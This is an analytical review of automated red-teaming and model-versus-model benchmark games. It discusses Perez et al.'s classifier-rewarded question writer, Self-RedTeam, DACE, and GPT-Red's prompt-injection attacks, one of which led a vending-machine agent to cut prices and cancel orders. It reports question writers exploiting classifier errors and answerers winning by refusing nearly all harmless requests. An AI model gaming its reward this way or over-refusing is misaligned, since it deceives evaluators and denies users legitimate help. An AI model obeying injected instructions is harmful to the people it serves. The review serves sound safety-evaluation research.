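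The system also drops any question whose two leading answers have similar numbers of votes, which would remove the evenly split version of the baker's question. But the writer's reward still peaks at 50% agreement, so the writer can be rewarded for questions that the answerer never trains on. Wrong labels are a bigger worry. If most attempts round 3.69 down to 3, the system would treat keeping the fraction as the error and write more questions to train the answerer not to do it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison finds a difference in reasoning without checking which side is right.

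## Question writers that look for harmful answers

In another version of the game, usually called red teaming, a question succeeds when it draws a harmful, false or otherwise unwanted answer. As with other open-ended requests, there is no reference answer, so a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) estimates from the question and reply how likely the reply is to be harmful.

The change fixes the problem with the baker's question that had missing words. The question writer would get no reward for it, because neither 10 nor 20 is a harmful answer. But the reward now depends on the classifier, and an answerer can avoid giving harmful answers by refusing every question.

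### Half a million questions for one chatbot

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and had Gopher write the questions too. The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. It flagged any reply that it gave at least a 0.5 probability of being offensive.

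With a short prompt and no examples, Gopher wrote 500,000 different questions, and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%. Adding earlier questions to the prompt, with a preference for those that had worked, more than doubled the rate. So did fine-tuning Gopher on successful questions. The researchers then trained the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning, using this reward:

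reward = −log(1 − r)

Here r is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. To preserve variety, they added a penalty for drifting from the starting model and tried it at three strengths.

| Source of questions | Replies flagged | Questions flagged | Three-word sequences that are unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Prompt with examples | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
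| Fine-tuning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| Paid human writers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

With the weak penalty, 78% of the questions contained the same word, so they would make a repetitive test set, as R-Zero's questions would. With the strong penalty, the questions came close to those of the human writers in both success and variety.

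The human writers relied more on questions that were themselves offensive, so the two approaches found partly different failures. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies from the chatbot, 37 never appeared in the human-written dataset.

### What a 2% false-alarm rate does

Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are harmful. A classifier that catches all of them but also flags 2% of the harmless answers will flag 100 harmful answers and 198 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the flagged answers are then false alarms, and the measured rate of harmful answers is about three times the true rate. The same selection effect concentrates broken questions among an answerer's failures.

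The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 198 | 34% |
| Only 0.5% of answers are harmful | 50 | 199 | 20% |
| A second classifier must agree | 100 | 4 | 96% |
| The writer exploits a classifier mistake | 90 | 1,178 | 7% |

Halving the true rate of harm lowers the measured rate by only 16%, so most of the improvement would not show up in the test results. The second classifier in the table has the same 2% false-alarm rate as the first, but its mistakes are independent. Two classifiers trained on similar data may flag the same harmless answers, in which case requiring both to agree would remove few of them.

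In the last row, the question writer has learned to ask one kind of question that always gets a harmless answer the classifier wrongly flags as harmful. These make up a tenth of its questions. The measured failure rate rises from 3% to nearly 13%, even though the writer finds fewer harmful answers than before.

If Perez and colleagues' classifier had a 2% false-alarm rate and missed no offensive replies, about 9,800 of its 18,444 flags would be wrong. Its actual false-alarm rate on those replies is hard to infer from its published scores. They chose it over an earlier classifier for its higher F1 score (87.5 against 80.8), although its accuracy was slightly lower (84.5% against 85.1%). These scores are incompatible if both classifiers were tested on the same items with "offensive" as the positive category. The chosen classifier's scores imply that at least 54% of the items were positive,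 while the earlier classifier's imply at most 46%.

The classifier was also biased towards flagging the first message of a conversation as offensive, because the people trying to provoke a chatbot in its training data had always spoken first. It initially flagged questions 3.5 times as often as replies. Putting "Hello" before each question cut the number of flagged questions by a factor of 3.5.

The reward can make the classifier's mistakes more attractive to the question writer. A reply with r = 0.9 earns 2.3 and one with r = 0.99 earns 4.6, so the writer gains most when the classifier is most certain, even though those replies are not always the most harmful. One of the replies that the classifier was most certain about said that the world would be better off if someone had killed Hitler as a baby, which may be tasteless but is hardly a serious failure.

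Replacing the classifier with a program doesn't remove the problem. Perez and colleagues used a program to search replies for text in the format of a US social security number, but a match doesn't show that the number belongs to anyone. The search found 825 different numbers. Only 32 were in the training data, and 31 of those looked fake, leaving one that might have been real.

Trained question writers learn to exploit gaps between a rule as intended and the program that checks it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a question writer that OpenAI trained to test its own models. In one example, from an earlier writer, the answerer had instructions to avoid certain symbols. The writer made an ordinary request whose natural answer would fail the program's check, although it arguably wouldn't break the rule as intended. Wallace and colleagues describe such ambiguous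 cases as a common trick among their question writers.

Classifiers also miss some harmful answers. Perez and colleagues point out that a classifier built to detect hate speech won't detect misinformation, so a question writer trained on its output isn't trained to look for false answers. They recommend using an unreliable classifier only to find candidates for other classifiers or people to check.

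### Training the answerer at the same time

Perez and colleagues trained their writer against a chatbot that never changed, and suggested training both models together as a next step. Later systems that do this have largely superseded their set-up. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both writer and answerer. It starts from 26,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless. The writer rewrites a request to make it harder to handle, and the answerer replies. The WildGuard classifier then checks whether the question is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

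The table shows the answerer's reward if each part is worth one point, leaving out a small reward for format.

| Question | Reply | Harm | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The writer receives the negative of the total. It also gets a bonus if the classifier labels a harmful request as harmful after rewriting, or a harmless one as harmless. The bonus discourages the writer from winning by turning a harmful request into a harmless one, or the reverse.

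Liu and colleagues compared joint training with training the answerer on a fixed set of questions. Both versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in the table also trained on examples of ordinary helpful answers. The first four rows give the share of harmful questions that drew a harmful answer, so lower is better. The last two rows give the share of harmless questions that the model answered.

| Test | Before training | Fixed questions | Joint training |
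|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest, harmful | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench, harmful | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN, harmful | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| XSTest, harmless | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

Joint training helped most on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the starting requests for the game. Its advantage over training on fixed questions was smaller on WildGuardTest and HarmBench, and there was no advantage on DAN. Joint training also made the model slightly less willing to answer harmless questions. Overall, the results favour joint training, but less strongly than the WildJailbreak result does alone.

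Self-RedTeam also lowered the success rates of three automated methods that adapt their questions to the answerer. The rates for the two single-question methods fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and from 17.0% to 10.5%. The third method, which plans a whole conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, which may explain why it helped less with conversations.

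Training with a different classifier helps check for reward exploitation. When Liu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard, it did better on most safety tests than the model trained with WildGuard, including on tests that WildGuard graded. If the original gains had come mainly from learning WildGuard's quirks, the model trained with WildGuard should have done better on those tests. Mistakes that both classifiers share could still have inflated the results.

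*MAGIC* (2026) uses separate models for the question writer and the answerer, and trains them in turn. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the question writer first, to keep the answerer from winning every round. With GRPO, neither model would learn from rounds that all ended the same way.

### Winning by refusing

Under Self-RedTeam's rewards, an answerer that refuses everything averages 1 out of a possible 2 points when half the questions are harmful and half are harmless, but it would average 2 if every question were harmful. Harmless questions are therefore essential to the game and to any test set that comes from it.

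In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, another safety method, LLM-LAT, almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. A test containing only harmful questions would have missed this drop and rated LLM-LAT close to perfect.

Harmless questions didn't always prevent excessive refusal in Self-RedTeam either. Without private reasoning before each answer, the same Llama model answered 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless questions after training. The full system answered 93.6%, down from 98.4% before training. Liu and colleagues credit the private reasoning, but the full system's training on ordinary helpful answers may also have contributed.

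They prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, the answerer's reply to every question is safe. This guarantee doesn't rule out excessive refusal. The proof covers a simpler game in which a refusal earns zero. The answerer can always refuse, so its average reward at equilibrium can't be negative. If any question led to a negative reward, the writer could ask it every time and push the average below zero.

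"Safe" here means safe according to the model that assigns the reward, and an answerer that refuses everything meets the condition. Refusing everything can be an equilibrium if the writer asks only questions for which no reply earns a higher reward than a refusal.

Self-RedTeam's refusal reward can also fail to reward safe answers. When asked for dangerous instructions, the answerer might explain the danger and offer a safe alternative. Unless the classifier counts this reply as a refusal, it earns 0, the same as refusing a harmless question. OpenAI's training for GPT-Red avoids this by accepting either a safe answer or a refusal, as appropriate.

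*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses similar rewards but counts any reply that the classifier labels "controversial" as harmful. This makes missed harm less likely but false alarms more likely. It could also teach the answerer to avoid legitimate but contested subjects, even if the answerer never refuses outright.

DACE also addresses a tendency for answerers to become vulnerable again to old questions as the writer moves on to new ones. It stores successful questions and asks some of them again. For a question with s successes and f failures, its estimate of the chance of success is:

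estimated chance = (1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

One success gives an estimate of 2/3. If the answerer then replies safely, the estimate falls to 1/2, still above the 0.45 threshold for removal. (The system also gradually discounts old results.) The store therefore keeps a dangerous question after one lucky reply. But it may keep false alarms for the same reason, so the answerer would repeatedly train on questions it had answered acceptably. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), which describes another jointly trained system, calls balancing safety and usefulness a remaining challenge.

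### Questions no user would ask

Perez and colleagues wanted natural questions, but their automatic check required little more than a question mark. When they had Gopher list groups of people to ask the chatbot about, the list included "Gnomes". An odd question can still expose a weakness that a determined attacker might use, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would receive a harmful answer. The same limit applies to the 3.7% failure rate, which was measured on questions Gopher wrote rather than on users' questions.

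GPT-Red uses stricter rules. Its main task is prompt injection, placing instructions in material such as a web page or email so that a model reading it obeys them instead of its user. The writer can change only material that a real outsider might control, and an attempt that breaks the rules gets no reward. In a separate game about harmful requests, the system rejects conversations that no user would plausibly have. It also rejects questions that already contain the harmful material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation.

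OpenAI trained the writer against many answerers, because earlier writers that were trained against a single answerer often settled on a narrow set of methods. The writer can also test drafts on the answerer before submitting a final version. The training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), says that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

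GPT-Red also succeeded outside its training games. An AI system was running a vending machine business in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the system to cut a price, order a new item to sell at a loss and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's questions to train GPT-5.6. On attacks, datasets and domains held out from training, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attempts, depending on the test. In a rerun of scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts. The spread in these results suggests that a single robustness score would depend heavily on the choice of test. GPT-Red also wrote many of the test attacks, so GPT-5.6 may have been better prepared for them than for attacks from an unrelated writer.

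OpenAI says it also tested for excessive refusal and found normal capabilities intact, IT Brief Australia reports. For its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it repeated tests with known attacks and ran new tests with its latest automated writers.

GPT-5.6 was also tested on attacks that people had written for the 2025 competition. The automatic marking recorded one success, but inspection showed that this was a marking error.

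## Whether the scores measure ability

A model that answers 10 to the clear version of the baker's question, where the correct answer is 20, has certainly failed that question. But any model slips occasionally, so a researcher would need its results on many such questions to conclude that it is weak at taking fractions of a remainder. The researcher would need questions from across mathematics to conclude that it is worse at mathematics than another model. People usually read game scores as evidence for this last conclusion, although the questions cover only what the other players chose to ask.

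### Agreement with established tests

Game designers mostly defend the broad claim that the scores measure ability by showing that their ranking resembles one from an established test. Henniger and Poesia had ten models play The Token Games. Each pair played two ten-round games, so each model wrote 90 puzzles. In each round, the model that wrote the puzzle lost if its own solution failed, won if its solution worked and the opponent's didn't, and drew if both worked.

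They converted the match results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. They report rank correlations of 0.58 with Humanity's Last Exam and 0.63 with GPQA Diamond. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Both figures leave out GPT-5.2, which came last in the game but third on Humanity's Last Exam. The table gives the correlations with and without it. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the rankings were unrelated, and researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

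| Comparison | All ten models | Without GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Elo and Humanity's Last Exam | 0.36 (p = 0.31) | 0.58 (p = 0.10) |
| Elo and GPQA Diamond | 0.50 (p = 0.14) | 0.63 (p = 0.07) |
| Answering win rate and Humanity's Last Exam | 0.48 (p = 0.16) | 0.75 (p = 0.02) |
| Answering win rate and GPQA Diamond | 0.61 (p = 0.06) | 0.74 (p = 0.02) |

Neither the 0.58 nor the 0.63 is significant, even with GPT-5.2 excluded, although the paper calls both significant. The answering win rates do better, but they include rounds that a model won because its opponent failed to write a valid puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro won all 90 of its rounds as an answerer, 30 by solving the puzzle and 60 because its opponent had not written a valid one.

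Henniger and Poesia suspect that the published scores for GPT-5.2 came from a setting with more reasoning than the one they used. That would be a good reason to leave GPT-5.2 out, but they don't confirm it, and the same mismatch could affect other models without producing an obvious outlier. Running GPT-5.2 again with more reasoning would be better than dropping it. Two of the ten scores for Humanity's Last Exam also come from substitute models, with GPT-5 Pro used in place of GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 in place of the DeepSeek model that played.

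Even a perfect correlation with an established test wouldn't show that the questions are sound. Suppose 30 of 100 questions have wrong reference answers and every model fails them. A model that would get 90% of sound questions right scores 63%, and one that would get 60% right scores 42%. All the scores shrink by the same proportion, so the models' ranking still matches their ranking on the established test.

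A perfect correlation with established scores would mean that the game had added nothing new about the order of the models. It might still be worth running, because new questions are easy to produce and models can't have memorised them. A low correlation is ambiguous, since the game could be measuring something new or mostly noise. Repeating the game with new questions would help to distinguish these possibilities. The case that it measures something new would be stronger still if adding game scores to the established scores improved predictions of how models do on a separate task.

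Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *League of LLMs*, repeated their game. Eight models wrote questions, answered each other's and marked the answers, in five runs for mathematics and five for programming. The rankings correlated at 0.71 with AIME 2024, a mathematics test, and at 0.93 with LiveCodeBench, a programming test. But the top four models in any two mathematics runs overlapped by only 70.7% on average, compared with 50% for random rankings. Two runs agreed on the best model about 43% of the time. Guo and colleagues call this high stability. The agreement is clearly better than chance, but one run would be a poor way to choose the best model.

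### Do good answerers write hard questions?

A game could add information by testing how well models write questions, if this skill differs from answering them. In The Token Games, the win rates in the two roles have a rank correlation of 0.85, which suggests that the skills are closely related. In MathDuels, each of 19 models attempts problems from all the others. Its published ratings for the two roles give a correlation of about 0.59, and Xu and colleagues describe the skills as "partially decoupled". Guo and colleagues see a clear separation in their programming game, citing o3-mini, which had the second-highest score for answering but set some of the easiest questions.

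These games define a hard question differently.

| Game | When a writer does well | If the writer gets its own question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The Token Games | Its one opponent fails | It loses the round |
| MathDuels | Few of the 18 other models succeed, allowing for their strength | The verifier can correct the answer |
| League of LLMs | The seven other models get low marks | No direct penalty |

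A writer in The Token Games therefore needs to be good at solving puzzles, which builds some of the correlation into the rules. Writers' own solutions failed on 358 of the 900 puzzles, including 88 of GPT-5.2's 90. However, the correlation is still about 0.87 if it uses only valid puzzles, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation. (The rule may still have some effect, because it removes hard puzzles that weak solvers wrote but couldn't solve.)

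The choice of answerer matters more. After the duels, Henniger and Poesia gave all 542 valid puzzles to both GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2. If puzzles count as hard when GPT-5.2 fails them, the correlation between writing hard puzzles and solving valid ones is about 0.89. If they count as hard when GPT-5 mini fails them, it is about 0.54. This gap is wider than the one between The Token Games and MathDuels, even though the puzzles and their writers are the same. Both estimates are rough because there are only ten writers, one of whom contributed just two valid puzzles.

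Two models strongly affect the MathDuels correlation. Grok-4.20-high ranked seventh at answering and last at writing, while Gemini-3-Flash-low ranked last at answering and eighth at writing. Without them, the correlation rises from 0.59 to 0.79. Dropping them after seeing the results is no more justified than dropping GPT-5.2, but the change shows how much the apparent separation between answering and writing depends on a few models.

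Noise in the ratings also makes two skills look less related than they are. Reliability is the correlation between two independent repeats of the same measurement, and it limits the correlation that a study can observe:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.8. If the answering ratings have a reliability of 0.95 and the writing ratings, which depend on about 30 problems per model, have a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.60, almost exactly the MathDuels figure.

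League of LLMs provides less evidence, because each model wrote only five programming questions across all runs. Marks also depended on qualities such as readability and speed, so a low mark didn't necessarily mean that the program was wrong. The studies probably disagree partly because they define a hard question differently, and chance could explain much of the remaining disagreement.

### The advantage of writing the test

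Pratt and colleagues point out that when a model writes both the questions and the reference answers, other models score well by agreeing with it. If 10% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that is always right scores 90%, and one that makes all the same mistakes scores 100%. ASK-E avoids part of this problem by scoring the question writer instead, but it still relies on a model's reference answers.

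Self-bias is the advantage a model has on a test it wrote. *Silencer* (2025) separates three possible causes: familiar wording, familiar subjects, and wrong reference answers that match the model's own mistakes. To isolate the effect of subject, for instance, people reworded the model's questions and supplied the answers. All three contributed, but wrong reference answers contributed most.

A model that writes the test can favour itself even more if it also marks the answers. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) tested this mainly on machine translation and found that the biases from writing and marking the test compounded. Each model ranked itself first relative to the consensus of its peers. In the models' weaker languages, a model's test texts tended to be repetitive in ways that it handled better than its competitors did. More varied texts reduced the bias, though not equally for every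 model.

An obvious remedy is to leave out each model's own questions. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test of indirect and playful comments on Chinese social media. Eight models wrote multiple-choice questions about what a comment meant in its context. Human annotators rejected 26% of the questions, revised some others and confirmed the reference answers, leaving 4,735 questions. The middle column of the table is the simple average of the seven other models' accuracies.

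| Model | Accuracy on its own questions | Other seven models on those questions | Accuracy on other models' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 97.3% | 78.4% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.8% | 87.3% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.3% | 52.5% | 71.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 95.9% | 93.0% | 81.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.8% | 69.7% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 88.2% | 67.7% | 65.9% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 80.8% | 53.2% | 72.2% |
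| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.5% | 44.7% | 72.6% |

Hong and colleagues compare the first and last columns and note that Claude scored 30 points higher on its own questions than on the others. But the two scores come from different questions, and the other models also scored well on Claude's. On Claude's questions, Claude beat the other models by only 2.5 points. Llama scored only about 9 points higher on its own questions than on the others, but it beat the other models by almost 37 points on its own questions.

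Human review could have created part of this advantage. The annotators removed faulty questions, so the writer was more likely to have correctly understood those that remained. A writer that interprets a comment the same way twice will do well on such a set. SKATE's filter gave question writers a similar advantage. Kimi is a striking exception, and it isn't clear why.

Leaving out a model's own questions also means that every model takes a different test. Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral, which rank second to fourth, wrote the three hardest sets, so each of them skipped one. A better method would estimate each model's strength as an answerer and the difficulty of its questions together. A simple version, which treats each accuracy as the sum of these two effects, cuts Llama's lead over GPT 5.5 from nearly ten points to about five. Qwen, which wrote the easiest questions, stays well ahead of every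 other model.

Differences in ability can also look like favouritism. In League of LLMs, OpenAI's models gave answers from their own family an average mark of 79.9 out of 100, and answers from other families 70.9. Guo and colleagues suggest that shared training or style may be part of the reason. However, the published averages imply that models from other developers also marked OpenAI's answers about seven points higher, so most of the nine-point gap probably reflects better answers.

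MathDuels may favour GPT-5.4-high, which is both its verifier and its highest-rated answerer. To check for this bias, Xu and colleagues verified 414 problems again with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two verifiers chose the same answer for 99.4% of the problems that both kept, so any bias is probably small. The comparison wouldn't reveal mistakes that both models make.

### Questions chosen against one model

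A test can also be unfair to the model that its makers tried to defeat. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this before games between language models became common. They used 18 models as adversaries to filter out easy questions, and found that stronger adversaries left harder sets. They also ran smaller experiments on Adversarial NLI and another dataset that people had written against a model. Stronger adversaries again lowered scores across models, but the adversary's own score fell disproportionately.

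Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and make unrelated mistakes. If test makers keep only the questions that the first model fails, that model scores 0% and the second scores 80%. Selecting against the second model instead would reverse the ranking.

MathDuels avoids this extreme case because it doesn't discard problems that a particular model solves. The Token Games is more prone to bias because writers see how their opponent did in earlier rounds and can adapt to its weaknesses. That is fair in a duel, but a test set made from the puzzles would be harder for that opponent than for other models. Humanity's Last Exam, which is often used as a comparison for these games, has a similar bias because its makers selected questions that particular models had failed.

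Another way to judge an adversarial question is to see whether skilled people can answer it. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure called AdvScore, which starts by fitting this formula to answers from people and models:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ × (β − θ)))

Here β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is how sharply the question separates different levels of skill. The score for a question is then:

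AdvScore = margin × (1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

The margin is the probability that skilled people succeed minus the probability that skilled models do. "Skilled" means above the average for their own group. The bonus κ is between 0 and 1 and rises with γ, while δ measures disagreement among the most skilled people. If skilled people succeed 90% of the time and skilled models 50%, the margin is 0.4. With κ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the score is 0.4 × (1 + 0.9) / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.69.

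Sung and colleagues include δ to penalise ambiguous questions such as "What is a capital of Georgia?", where both Atlanta and Tbilisi are correct, but δ as they define it can't do this well. It measures the spread of the experts' estimated probabilities, so it can't exceed 0.5 and never removes more than a third of the score. Skill also makes little difference on an ambiguous question, so γ is near zero, every expert has a probability of about one half, and δ is near zero too. The Georgia question still gets a low score, but only because people and models both have probabilities near one half, which leaves almost no margin between them.

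The researchers compared four datasets, and only two had positive scores: their own AdvQA, at 0.31, and TrickMe, at 0.13. Bamboogle scored −0.21 because skilled models did better on it than skilled people. TrickMe's score was the highest in 2020 but fell sharply over the next four years as models improved, so an adversarial test can become much less informative even if its questions stay the same.

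Hong and colleagues' results show why it is useful to compare models' scores with people's. People answered 90.8% of a random sample of 300 questions correctly, but only 64.1% of the 343 that annotators had revised. Models scored 30–40% on the revised questions, which would look like a serious weakness without the human result. Some of the difficulty probably comes from disagreement about what the comments meant. The comparison is less useful for mathematics problems that very few people can solve.

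### How many separate measurements there are

Xu and colleagues base their ratings on 10,062 outcomes from 18 models that each attempted the same 559 valid problems. Those outcomes are not independent, because a flaw or an unusual trick in one problem can affect all 18 attempts. About 39% of the problems (roughly 218) do not separate the answerers, because every model solved them.

A standard formula estimates how many independent outcomes would give the same precision for the overall solve rate:

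effective number = total outcomes / (1 + (outcomes per problem − 1) × r)

r is the correlation between outcomes on the same problem. If r is 0.3, the 10,062 outcomes are worth about 10,062 / 6.1, or 1,650 independent ones. A model's writing rating has an even smaller basis, because it depends on about 30 problems however many models attempt them.

To estimate the uncertainty in the ratings, Xu and colleagues resampled the data 10,000 times, keeping the number of problems from each writer the same. This shows roughly how the ratings might change if the same 19 models had written different problems, but not how they might change with different writers. The study of Chinese comments suggests that the choice of writers could matter a great deal.

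Even with the same writers, each model's best and worst plausible ranks are about five places apart on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, ranks seventh but could be from fourth to twelfth. The leaderboard can distinguish the strongest models from the weakest, but often not models with neighbouring ranks. The ranges are conservative because they use the least favourable plausible rating for every other model. Comparing two models directly on problems both attempted might distinguish some pairs that the ranges don't.

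The top position also depends on how much weight writing gets. Gemini-3.1-Pro-high leads GPT-5.4-high by 151 points in writing but trails it by 54 in answering. MathDuels weights the two roles equally, which puts Gemini first. If answering counted for more than about 74% of the total, GPT-5.4 would lead.

League of LLMs has a similar problem with its sample size. Guo and colleagues treat 1,960 mathematics marks as independent when they test for differences between models. But the marks come from only 40 questions, and seven models marked each answer, so the test overstates how certain the differences are. Averaging the marks for each answer and then treating each question as one unit would give a fairer estimate.
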